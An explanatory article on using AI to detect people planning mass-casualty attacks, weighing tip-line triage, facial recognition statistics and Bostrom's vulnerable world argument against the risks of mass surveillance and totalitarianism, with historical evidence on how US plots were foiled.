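# Using AI to detect and detain malicious actors, and the risks of AI surveillance and policing

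## What does it mean for AI to detect and stop a malicious actor?

Police forces, intelligence agencies and technology companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to look for people who intend serious violence. AI may help a few people do great harm. It may also help the authorities find those people before they act, but the same methods would work just as well for monitoring everyone else.

Many people who worry about small actors misusing AI also worry about large ones misusing it. Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, lists both risks in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Small actors might use AI to build biological or cyber weapons, and large ones might use it to build a totalitarian state. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts anonymously rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. Their ratings placed weapons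 and cyberattacks among the five most severe risks for the next five years, along with the centralisation of power. Even assuming pragmatic mitigations, the experts gave each a better than 10% chance of catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures are averages of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, so they are better evidence of how worried the experts are than of how large the risk is.

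A malicious actor is a person or group that intends serious harm to others and is preparing to carry it out. Someone who only posts violent fantasies does not meet this definition, though their messages may look much like those of someone who does. A detection system is the whole process of collecting data, flagging people or events, having someone assess the flags, and passing the serious ones on for action. AI usually performs only one or two of these steps, so the software alone rarely deserves the credit or blame for the result.

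### One plot, link by link

In a hypothetical case, a dismissed laboratory technician plans to release a poison in the ticket hall of a railway station. Over three months he orders equipment from two suppliers, asks a chatbot about ventilation, walks through the station four times with his phone in his pocket, and says something at dinner that frightens his sister into calling a police tip line.

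The first step is to collect the traces of what the technician did, which are held by different people and companies. The suppliers have his orders, the chatbot company has his conversations, a phone network has his locations, and only his sister heard what he said at dinner. Each piece looks insignificant alone. In February 2026, during a contract dispute with the US Department of War, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that powerful AI can assemble such scattered, harmless-looking data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life, automatically and at massive scale. He added that the US government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. There is less evidence about what intelligence agencies can do with AI. For *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, the campaign group Privacy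 International pieced together leaks, procurement requests and public statements, and concluded that agencies can probably use AI to map relationships, track movement and identify targets. The agencies do nearly all of this in secret, so outsiders cannot tell how well it works. It is for legislators and judges to decide whether anyone may gather the technician's records, and whether that takes a warrant.

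Next, something has to draw attention to him. A flag is an automated signal that a person, message or event deserves a closer look. The FBI uses flags on its tip line, which received an average of 4,300 calls and electronic tips a day, according to The Washington Times (2024). In remarks collected in the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026), FBI director Kash Patel said that AI tools transcribe the call, draft a summary, compare it with other open threats and give the tip a "lead value", which moves the most alarming calls up the queue for human examiners. The Department of Justice lists the tool in its inventory of AI uses as "Complaint lead value probability".

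In 2024 an FBI official told reporters that language models reviewed tips after a human had looked at them. A model used that way can only add to what the human caught, whereas one that ranks calls before anyone reads them can also push the sister's call far down the list. The two accounts may describe different tools running side by side. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, found that documents about the system mention mistakes it can make. Patel claims that AI triage stopped a school massacre in North Carolina, but his claim leaves open whether examiners would have caught the tip without it.

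The chatbot company may itself have flagged the questions about ventilation. Its staff make a referral if they then decide, on their own initiative, to give the technician's details to the police.

A person then assesses the flag. An examiner reads the transcript, rings the sister back and tries to find out whether the equipment has an innocent use. Software can summarise and translate. Patel says that current models translate with 80% accuracy, leaving linguists free to concentrate on the other 20%, but this requires someone to know which 20% is wrong. A larger worry is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it. Biometric Update's *FBI's AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn't keeping up* warned that automation bias can turn an investigator's hunch into a "hit". A human reviewer is a safeguard only if they have the time and authority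 to overrule the score. An agency may also rely on tools it hasn't checked. The FBI disclosed nine high-impact AI uses in January 2026 and had completed none of the required risk-management steps for them, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). By August the bureau had approved 139 uses of AI, while its public inventory listed 50.

If the sister gives a name, identification takes a minute. If instead an anonymous caller describes a man filming the vents, and the police have only a camera image, face matching might help. A 2026 briefing by POST, which informs the UK Parliament about science and technology, explains how it works. Software finds the face in the image, converts its features into a numerical template and computes a similarity score against each template in a database. It then discards matches that score below a chosen threshold,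 which some British police systems set at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising the threshold produces fewer wrong matches but also misses more correct ones.

British police run such searches after an incident. They also use live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist in real time. Live cameras in the ticket hall would pick out the technician only if officers had already put him on the watchlist. The Home Office stresses in its factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) that an officer on the spot decides what to do after an alert.

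Intervention can mean that a supplier cancels an order, two officers visit a suspect, or a judge signs a search warrant. AI does little at this stage beyond updating the case file. People choose how and when to intervene, and the choice is difficult because an early visit may end the plot but also make it impossible to prove that there was one.

Detention is a legal decision, so a British officer who receives a live facial recognition alert still needs reasonable grounds to think that the person has committed an offence, and a justification for the arrest. In one case from the Home Office factsheet, live facial recognition in London led police to a 73-year-old man who was carrying a knife and walking with a six-year-old girl. A court order barred him from being alone with a child under 14, so the walk itself was an offence, and he went to prison for two years. The technician is under no such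 order. Until he breaks the law, a high score only gives the police a reason to look at him more closely.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Several quantities describe how well a flagging tool works. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, 10 of whom are planning an attack. That number is unrealistically high, but it keeps the arithmetic easy. The base rate is the share of the watched population that is planning an attack, here 1%. The tool flags 9 of the 10 plotters, so its sensitivity, the share of plotters it flags, is 90%. It also flags 99 of the 990 innocent residents, so its false positive rate, the share of innocent people it flags, is 10%.

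The police now have a list of 108 names, 9 of them plotters. Precision is the share of flagged people who really are plotters, here 9 out of 108, or one in twelve. People often confuse precision with the false positive rate. Eleven in twelve flags in this town are wrong, even though a false positive rate of 10% sounds as if only one in ten would be.

If the town had only one plotter, the same tool would still flag about 100 innocent people, but its precision would fall to about one in a hundred at best. In a whole country, where plotters are far rarer than one in a thousand, the same arithmetic gives a much lower precision.

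Face matching can be precise even when targets are rare. The Home Office puts the live system's sensitivity, the chance that it recognises someone who is on the watchlist, at 89%, and the chance of a false alert at 1 in 6,000 at most with 10,000 images on the list. POST reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were true, a precision of 99.5%. It puts the false positive rate at 0.0003%, which is better than the Home Office's worst case. That rate implies that the cameras scanned just over three million faces and produced roughly one true alert for every 1,600 of them.

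That impressive result doesn't transfer to the technician, because the camera system has a photograph of the person it is meant to find. A system that infers intent from purchases and messages has nothing comparable to match against, and it is also much harder to test. Evaluators can test the camera system by walking volunteers whose faces are on a watchlist past a camera and counting the misses. Nobody has a list of the plotters whom the other system overlooked, so its sensitivity is usually a guess.

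### Watching a suspect, a population or a disease

Targeted surveillance means watching particular people because of prior suspicion, as when the police follow the technician's phone because his sister called. Mass surveillance means collecting or analysing data on a whole population without prior suspicion of each person. Searching the location records of everyone in the city for phones that passed through the station four times would be mass surveillance, even if the search produced only his name. British law uses different terms. In a challenge to the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the High Court (2019) contrasted "bulk" powers with powers directed at a particular individual.

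Defenders of bulk collection object to the phrase "mass surveillance" because they see storing records as different from watching people, provided the law restricts who may look at the records and why. This argument was stronger when an analyst had to read the records. Software can now search all of them, and a human sees only what it flags. Whether this puts everybody under surveillance or almost nobody depends on whether the automated search counts as surveillance or only the human reading does.

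Some checks avoid the problem by applying only at choke points, which are steps an attacker must take, such as ordering DNA, where a check affects few other people. A policy paper from Harvard's Belfer Center proposes a federal licence for sensitive laboratory equipment, with checks on buyers and tracking of later transfers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that customers would not own the machines. (Bostrom also argues that a general defence against the most dangerous possible inventions would require surveillance of everyone.) Either scheme might have stopped the technician if the attack had required regulated supplies, but neither would have helped if everything needed was available from a hardware shop.

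Finding an outbreak is a different task from finding a plot, although discussions of bioterrorism often conflate the two. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes early-warning systems that would look for anomalies in clinical, agricultural and environmental data, and in metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample. Expert teams would interpret the results. OpenAI includes natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents among the threats, as well as deliberate attacks. Such a system can work without suspects, and a sample of a city's wastewater doesn't identify individuals. However, it generally detects an attack only after the pathogen has been released, when people may already be ill.

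Preventing a crime also differs from solving one, and much of the published success of police AI is in solving past crimes. Preventive policing means stopping a crime before someone commits it, and predictive policing means using data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved. British police run more than 25,000 facial image searches a month on their national database after incidents, and the Home Office credits this method with identifying 127 suspects from the riots of August 2024. In each of these searches, the police knew that a crime had happened and had a picture of someone connected with it. Live facial recognition in London led to more than 1,300 arrests between January 2024 and September 2025, but the police were already looking for the people they arrested. Arresting a wanted rapist may well prevent another attack, but it is not evidence that the same cameras could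 identify a first-time attacker in advance.

A surveillance system justified by one of these purposes can later be used for another, which is called function creep. POST notes that British police have run facial searches on the passport database, which holds images that over 45 million people supplied in order to travel. The campaign group Liberty's page *Facial Recognition* describes Home Office plans to extend the technology from policing to general immigration enforcement.

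### Today's tools and superintelligence

Three kinds of software perform most of the tasks described so far. Face matchers compare templates. Classifiers, which engineers train on labelled examples, sort new items into categories, usually with a score attached. A tool that rates tips by how likely they are to be worth pursuing is a classifier. Language models, which learn from very large amounts of text, can summarise a call, translate an intercepted message or collect the information about one man from forty documents. All three exist, and their error rates can in principle be measured, even where the agency that runs them has not published any.

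Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some people in the industry expect something like it soon. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that if progress continues on its present curve, AI will be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years. He adds that continued progress "is not certain".

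People often defend claims about one of these with evidence about the other. Someone who proposes that AI could find the one bioterrorist in a country may cite the Metropolitan Police's 99.5% figure, which measures how well a camera recognises a face already on file. It is as common to make the opposite mistake and cite a wrongful arrest caused by a poor face match as evidence against far more capable systems. Such an arrest is a good reason to distrust that tool and the officers who relied on it, but it is weak evidence of what a more capable system could infer from a suspect's purchases, messages and movements. Even evidence about existing tools goes out of date quickly, because language models improve so much each year that a test result means little without its date and the model's name.

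Some difficulties would remain however capable the AI was. A superintelligence might have a far lower false positive rate than today's classifiers, and it might connect two equipment orders with a question about ventilation when every human examiner had missed the link. But it would still depend on somebody having collected those records. If the technician had paid cash, asked no chatbot and kept quiet at dinner, it would have very little to analyse. And even if it correctly concluded that he was likely to attack, a court would still have to decide whether a likelihood is enough to lock him up.

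## Why might preventing catastrophe require watching everyone?

Societies can tolerate detection systems that miss a careful plotter, because most such attackers can kill only a few people. If one attacker could kill millions, missing that person would matter far more, and the obvious way to prevent it would be to record everyone. Bostrom gives the best-known version of this argument, and much of the later debate responds to him.

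In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones do some harm, and a black one by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

### A bomb made of glass, metal and a battery

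In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The bombs that followed needed several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes", Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

He argues that secrecy would fail. Szilard could hardly persuade other physicists to keep quiet without explaining why, and each explanation would spread the secret. If the government closed every physics department, the dismissed physicists would try to guess why, and some would guess right. Foreign scientists would make the same discovery on their own. Seizing the materials would fail too, because nobody can collect every piece of glass in a country. In the version he calls optimistic, bombs destroy many cities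 and the survivors give up glass and electricity. The authorities enforce the ban with paid informers, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring.

Nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to build, but nobody in 1933 could have known that they would be. The difficulty of making the fissile material protects cities. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that energy is not what makes the weapons expensive, since about $50,000 of wholesale electricity contains as much energy as a one-kiloton explosion.

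Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, which today is more than a billion people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three parts:

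- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has no reliable way of solving problems that require states to cooperate, especially where their security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few of them would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. These few are the "apocalyptic residual".

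The case for watching individuals rests on technologies that put mass destruction within reach of small groups. A technology can be harder to use than the glass-and-battery bomb and still be this dangerous. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device. But if the same group could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he expects that civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. He also considers weapons that reward whichever state strikes first, and damage that builds up from the small acts of billions of people. Domestic surveillance matters less for these threats, and he thinks it could even make conflict between states worse.

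He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. One reason for optimism is that if a very simple recipe for disaster existed, somebody or something would have stumbled on it by now. Nielsen answers that random processes produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas a scientist who understands a material can search them deliberately. That is a good reply, but it doesn't show that such a recipe exists. Nielsen accepts that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all technologies that anyone might ever invent.

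### Why secrecy, bans and deterrence fall short

Bostrom sees four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change what people want, police so well that no individual can carry out an attack, or govern globally so that states cooperate. He rejects a general halt to technology because it would require ending inventive activity almost everywhere and would itself be a catastrophe.

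Changing what people want would reduce the risk less than one might expect. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction would cut the risk from this kind of technology by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. If an invention let an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks the number they could kill may be about as likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. The number of attackers it would take to devastate civilisation is just as uncertain, and might be anywhere from one to thousands.

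Halving the number of attackers therefore averts disaster only if the number needed to cause it lies between the old total and the new one. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of two covers about 0.3 of the distance of a factor of ten. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale across four factors of ten, the chance that halving averts disaster is about 0.3 divided by 4, or 7.5%, which is in the middle of his range.

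The same arithmetic applies to the police. A force that stopped half of all attackers would also remove only about 7.5 percentage points of risk. One that stopped 99% would cut the number of successful attackers a hundredfold, which is two of the four factors of ten, and so would remove 50 points. On these assumptions, mediocre surveillance is a poor trade-off, as is any other mediocre measure taken alone.

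Three narrower measures also fail as general solutions, in Bostrom's view. Censorship works only until someone rediscovers the idea. Restricting materials works well if the attacker needs something rare, but is useless if the ingredients are already in every home. Deterrence works on people who fear punishment, but he thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. He gives no data for the figure, but even a much smaller one would be alarming if each of those people could destroy a city.

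This leaves policing and global governance, and some technologies would require both. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a country that declined to monitor its citizens would put everyone else at risk. He therefore says no state could be allowed to opt out, not even one whose constitution protects privacy.

### How reliable the watching would have to be

A short formula, which is not in his paper, shows how demanding this is. Let *a* be the average number of serious attempts a year, *d* the probability that the authorities stop any one of them, and *T* the number of years. On average, *a*(1 − *d*) attempts succeed each year. If attempts occur independently at a steady rate, the chance that none succeeds in *T* years is

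exp(−*a*(1 − *d*)*T*).

If there is one attempt a year and the authorities stop 99% of attempts, the expected number of successes in a century is one, and the chance of none is exp(−1), or 37%. If they stop 99.9%, the expected number falls to 0.1 and the chance of none rises to 90%. The table gives the chance for other rates.

| Share of attempts stopped | One attempt every ten years | One attempt a year | Ten attempts a year |
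|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Flagged plotters still have to be stopped, so *d* can't exceed the system's sensitivity and will usually be lower. With one attempt a year, a tool that flagged 90% of plotters, like the one in the imaginary town, would leave almost no chance of a safe century.

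Nobody knows the value of *a* in the formula, because no small group has yet had a weapon of this kind. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which they may not be. If one group finds a blind spot and tells others about it, a system that had stopped 99.9% of attempts for decades could miss several in a row. The formula could also overstate the risk, because it treats every success as fatal to civilisation. That would be true of the worst pathogens but not of a bomb that destroys one city.

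### The freedom tag

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive surveillance might look like. Everyone wears a device around the neck, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". It has microphones and cameras pointing in several directions, and it continuously uploads encrypted video and audio. AI classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.

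The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Police may arrest a wearer who carries on after repeated warnings. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can monitor them, which includes most indoor spaces. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Both AI and human overseers check the officers for abuse.

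This would close the gap the laboratory technician could have used. The tag would record him paying cash for his equipment and filming the vents, as well as what he said at dinner. Encryption wouldn't help him, because the cameras would capture whatever he typed and read. The software and the officer would still have to recognise what the equipment was for.

Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year. He presents $140 as a price that would make the scheme affordable, not as an estimate of what the tag would have cost at the time. He adds that at this price the system would plausibly save money overall, by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. That saving depends on using the tag against ordinary crime,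 so the financial case already includes function creep.

He also mentions less extensive versions. Only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" might have to wear the tag. Or the software might send an anonymised clip to 100 random citizens and pass it to the authorities only if at least ten thought it deserved investigation. Requiring ten votes would stop one official from pursuing a personal enemy, but would do less to protect an unpopular minority.

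A government that waited for a specific danger to appear might not have time to respond. Building a system for watching everyone would take many years, and the warning might come only hours or days ahead, for example if a blogger explained how anyone could turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon. Nick Bostrom therefore suggests that a state could build the capacity in advance and leave most of it switched off. He concedes that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later government would only have to switch the system on.

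Bostrom himself lists other dangers. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on people who now find refuge in anonymity. People who believe everything they say is on the record may become guarded and conventional. A world government controlled by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way. Bostrom says almost nothing about how to weigh these dangers against the benefits, and he gives no overall verdict.

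Readers have often missed that his claim is conditional. The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell covered his Vancouver talk about the paper under the headline *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. In the same article, he says the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but observes that a general capacity to survive a black ball would require extremely effective preventive policing, supported by mass surveillance, along with better ways of solving global coordination problems. The claim is still strong, because the paper treats the need for surveillance as a reason to support building it now, and that reason gets stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true.

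### Few people want this, and technology can be steered

Very few people want mass death for its own sake, and those who do are rarely good at organising it. Groups that use violence to get something else may be open to negotiation. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin as weapons failed. Bostrom replies that even one person who wants mass death could cause it once the means are easy enough, and that both Aum and al-Qaeda sought biological and nuclear weapons and would probably have used them. The record supports his claim that some groups want such weapons, but it also supports his critics' claim that these groups rarely have the skill to carry out an attack, which AI might supply.

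The number of would-be destroyers can also change. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule radicalises people. He names the effect after a scientist in a Liu Cixin novel who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If expanding surveillance led to tyranny, it could create more of the people it was meant to catch. In the formula, if a system stops 99% of attempts but doubles their number from one to two a year, the chance of a safe century is 14% instead of 37%. But fiction is weak evidence of the effect's size, and attempts would have to rise enormously to cancel out a system that really stopped 99% of them.

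Another way to reduce the danger is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, an approach Bostrom supports and calls differential technological development. He would discourage work on laser isotope separation, which could make uranium enrichment easier, and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. Even a month's delay could matter if the danger lasts only until a defence is ready, but delay doesn't help if the defence never comes.

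Ćirković wants to go further and map the possible technologies in advance, so that researchers could avoid the black balls. He compares the map to a mechanic's mental picture of a car, which is good enough to find a fault without describing every part. The comparison is too favorable, because mechanics work on machines that someone has already built, while the map would have to cover technologies that don't exist yet. A map accurate enough to help researchers avoid dangerous technologies would also help attackers find them. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can increase risk by producing dangerous information. Restraint is more plausible in particular fields, where scientists already know roughly which experiments could go badly wrong.

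### Resilience and restricted inputs

A society may not need to find the attacker if the attack does little damage. Vaccines, masks and cleaner indoor air would limit a pandemic whether it started deliberately or naturally. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for favouring such protective technologies, an approach he calls defensive acceleration.

Whether an engineered virus is a black ball depends on how cheap and widespread the defences are when someone releases it. Nielsen observes that the same thing can be more or less dangerous in different surroundings. People's immune systems partly determine whether a molecule can start a pandemic, and fire does less damage in a city with fire engines and flame-resistant materials. Some of Bostrom's defenders answer that a true black ball devastates civilisation by default, so ordinary defences have by definition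 already failed, but this assumes the point in dispute. Bostrom himself says that a period of vulnerability ends once protection becomes reasonably affordable.

There are two better replies to the case for resilience. The first is that a defence has to work almost everywhere, because an attacker only has to succeed once in one place. Inventing a vaccine or an air filter is much easier than getting it to eight billion people. The second is that a good defence against some weapons may never exist. Bostrom suggests that nuclear explosions may be an example.

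Nielsen says that markets also provide too little protection, because a firm that provides it collects only part of the benefit. When a firm makes a building's air safer, for example, people outside the building are also less likely to catch a disease. He says that neither Bostrom nor Buterin has solved this problem, and suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others, somewhat like a carbon tax. Such a tax is hardest to set for a catastrophe that has never happened.

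Controls on supplies can also provide much of the protection. Nielsen recounts that the American weapons designer Ted Taylor knew of a crude bomb design so simple that he refused to describe it. The design is harmless without plutonium, which is hard to make and which states control under the non-proliferation treaty. US institutions that handle dangerous pathogens must assess the staff who will have access to them. Bostrom argues that an attacker can look for a country with laxer rules, and that such checks focus on samples of microbes when knowledge and technology are becoming the greater worry. He thinks the checks are most useful in the first years after a dangerous discovery, while only specialists can exploit it.

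None of these measures comes close to stopping 99.9% of attacks alone, but together they might. Suppose that checks on supplies stop nine in ten attempts, targeted police work stops nine in ten of the rest, and vaccines and clean air keep nine in ten of the remaining attacks from becoming catastrophes. Only one attempt in a thousand would then end in catastrophe, which is as good as a surveillance system that stops 99.9%. These numbers are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the layers fail independently. They may not, since a group clever enough to make a pathogen without regulated supplies may also be clever enough to avoid the police. Even so, the calculation undermines the inference that we need to watch everyone because we need extreme reliability. That inference holds only for attacks that need nothing scarce and that no affordable defence can contain.

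### Trading one catastrophe for another

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a totalitarian regime could become permanent. Past regimes weakened when leaders died and their successors lost faith in the system, and when people could see that freer countries were richer. Better surveillance would help a regime keep its own officials in line, and a world government would have no freer neighbours. Caplan guessed that a totalitarian world government had a 5% chance of emerging within a thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more, rising to 25% if the number of countries fell to one. These figures are one man's judgement, but they show why a global version of the tag is much more dangerous than a national one.

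Bostrom gives three answers to the risk of abuse. First, designers could limit it by requiring several independent bodies to consent before the system operates and showing each official only the information needed for a given decision. Second, a careful system built in calm times might prevent a cruder one built in panic after an attack. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Third, some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting if the risk of devastation were high enough.

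The last answer is weaker than it looks because he sets the threshold for devastation well below extinction. Humanity might recover from such a catastrophe, whereas the tyranny Caplan describes may never end. Surveillance therefore makes sense only if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by considerably more than it raises the risk of tyranny, and nobody has a credible estimate of either effect.

Nielsen asks whether anyone could design surveillance that protects liberty while suppressing catastrophic risks, though he doesn't offer a design. He calls the goal "provably beneficial surveillance", by which he means very strong guarantees, not a literal mathematical proof. He finds it encouraging that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, and seems to have done relatively little harm with it. But Apple has competitors and can't arrest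 anyone, so its record is weak evidence of how a state monopoly would behave. He argues more convincingly that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, so there are obvious improvements to try.

Émile Torres doubts that human governments could prevent catastrophe. In a 2018 chapter published under the name Phil Torres, Torres argues that states lose the ability to enforce the law against people who hold dangerous technologies as those technologies spread, and that more surveillance doesn't restore it. Torres concludes that the only plausible solution is a world government run by a friendly superintelligence. Bostrom is more optimistic about ordinary states. He thinks the technology of 2019, used to the fullest, could already have protected civilisation against a considerable part of the range of easy-to-use weapons.

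The disagreement depends largely on how recognisable the preparations are. A camera and a modest classifier might spot someone assembling a known device. But if an attack is based on a discovery published last week, picking out the attacker from millions of people doing legitimate chemistry and biology might well require an AI that understands the science better than the attacker does. An AI that capable would make the tag more effective, but people would have to be sure of its aims before they put it in charge of the police.

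## What can AI add to the search for plots?

American authorities learned of most of the terrorist plots they stopped in the two decades before 2010 because someone told them. Often a plotter had tried to recruit a man who was secretly working for the police, or a worried relative or shop assistant had called them. Analysts rarely uncovered a plot by piecing together scattered records, which is the task people most often have in mind for AI.

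### How plots came to light

In *The Plots that Failed*, Dahl (2011) used press reports, court records and government statements to study 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets between 1987 and October 2010. The plotters tried and failed to carry out 15 and abandoned nine. Another 24 failed for unclear reasons. The authorities stopped the other 128, 89 of them domestic. The table shows what helped them stop the domestic plots, some of which count in more than one row.

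| What helped to stop the plot | Domestic plots (out of 89) |
|---|---|
| Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public | 66 |
| Intercepted calls and emails, or internet monitoring | 11 |
| Chance encounters with police | 8 |
| Intelligence from overseas | 7 |
| Interrogation of detainees | 7 |
| Other police work | 6 |
| Threats or announcements by the plotters | 5 |

A typical case began in January 2006, when a group of men asked an electronics shop to copy a video onto a DVD. A shop assistant saw the men in the video firing what he thought were automatic rifles, and he called the police. The FBI watched the men for 15 months and placed two informants in the group, one of whom recorded more than 100 hours of conversation. Agents arrested the men when two of them tried to buy machine guns, and a court convicted five of conspiring to kill soldiers at the Fort Dix army base.

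*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) examined 86 plots against American targets from 1999 to 2009, of which 18 were carried out. Of the 68 that failed earlier, members of the public noticed the first clue in 20, federal law enforcement in 20, state and local police in 15, and intelligence agencies in 13. In 12 cases the first clue was a report of a specific plot from a member of the public, and in another 12 it was a plotter approaching an informant or undercover agent. Finding links to other investigations or intelligence files, which the study calls "connecting the dots", triggered the full investigation in only three cases.

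Carafano, Zuckerman and McNeill (2011) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, read the record differently. Their report, *39 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11*, credits the successes overwhelmingly to the information sharing and intelligence gathering that began under President George W. Bush. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since "intelligence gathering" can include running informants.

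There are better reasons to treat the figures with caution. Both studies rely on public information, and agencies have more reason to hide an interception than a phone call from a shop assistant. Some plots might have gone nowhere without the informant, and defence lawyers often argue entrapment. Dahl also notes that he studied only failures, so he can't tell whether informants were just as common in the plots that succeeded. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* describes a later project that compares failed and successful attacks, covering 121 jihadist plots in the US and 314 in allied countries between 1993 and 2017. Still, 66 against 11 is a large gap for secrecy alone to explain. In a review two decades after the September 11 attacks, Dahl again credited traditional law enforcement with preventing the vast majority of the failed attacks he considered.

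### A database of nearly every call

The US National Security Agency (NSA) took nearly the opposite approach, though few people knew this until 2013. It obtained records of most Americans' calls from telephone companies and kept them for five years. The records included the numbers, times and durations of calls, but not the conversations. An analyst could search only for a number that one of 22 officials had reasonable grounds to associate with terrorism. The search returned that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, the last step alone would reach a million numbers.

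The method returned results almost instantly, whereas asking phone companies for one suspect's records took days. Its results also went back five years, while companies had to keep records for only 18 months. It could also show that two suspects shared a contact whom nobody had a reason to investigate. In principle, a computer might find an unknown conspirator this way.

After Edward Snowden revealed the programme, the intelligence agencies listed 54 counterterrorism successes that had involved either it or a separate programme that collected the content of foreigners' communications. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog with access to the classified files, found that only 12 involved the phone records. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) sorts these 12 by what the records achieved, with some cases in more than one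 group. In five, the records indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no American connection, which saved investigators' time. In seven, they added or confirmed details that the FBI had nearly always obtained independently. In four, they provided quick leads in an urgent investigation, but none of these leads helped to stop an attack.

The records arguably identified an unknown suspect in only one case. He had sent money to a foreign terrorist group but was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him without them. The board knew of no case in which the records had directly helped to discover or disrupt a plot.

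The government rejected the board's finding that the programme was illegal (ABC News, *White House Rejects Board Urging to Halt Surveillance*, 2014). The Benton Institute's *White House rejects privacy board findings* quotes press secretary Jay Carney as saying that President Obama believed the programme, combined with other signals intelligence, had made Americans safer and disrupted potential plots. That claim covers all the programmes together, whereas the board had asked what the phone records contributed. The board had already accepted that intelligence is cumulative and that a tool can be useful without providing the decisive clue. It had looked for smaller contributions and found that most of them duplicated the FBI's work. In a later report, it asked the agencies to develop a way to measure whether such programmes worked, but they had not done so by January 2015, according to The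 Intercept (2015).

Better software might not have rescued the programme. Its searches were already fast, but call records contain little about people's intentions, and the FBI could get a known suspect's records without the programme. AI can help more when investigators have material they don't have time to read or compare.

### Where investigators run short

AI can most obviously help where police have too few people to read what they collect. They may seize a laptop with thousands of documents, or find hundreds of hours of sermons online, in languages that few of their staff speak. Software can transcribe the recordings, translate all the material and search it by meaning. To search by meaning, it converts each passage into a long list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. An analyst can then look for people discussing possible targets without having to guess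 which words they used.

Such tools can also read pictures of text. In 2009 the authorities secretly searched the laptop of Najibullah Zazi, who was planning a suicide attack on the New York subway, and found an image of nine handwritten pages on how to make a bomb. A keyword search would miss such an image, but an AI model could find it among thousands of photographs.

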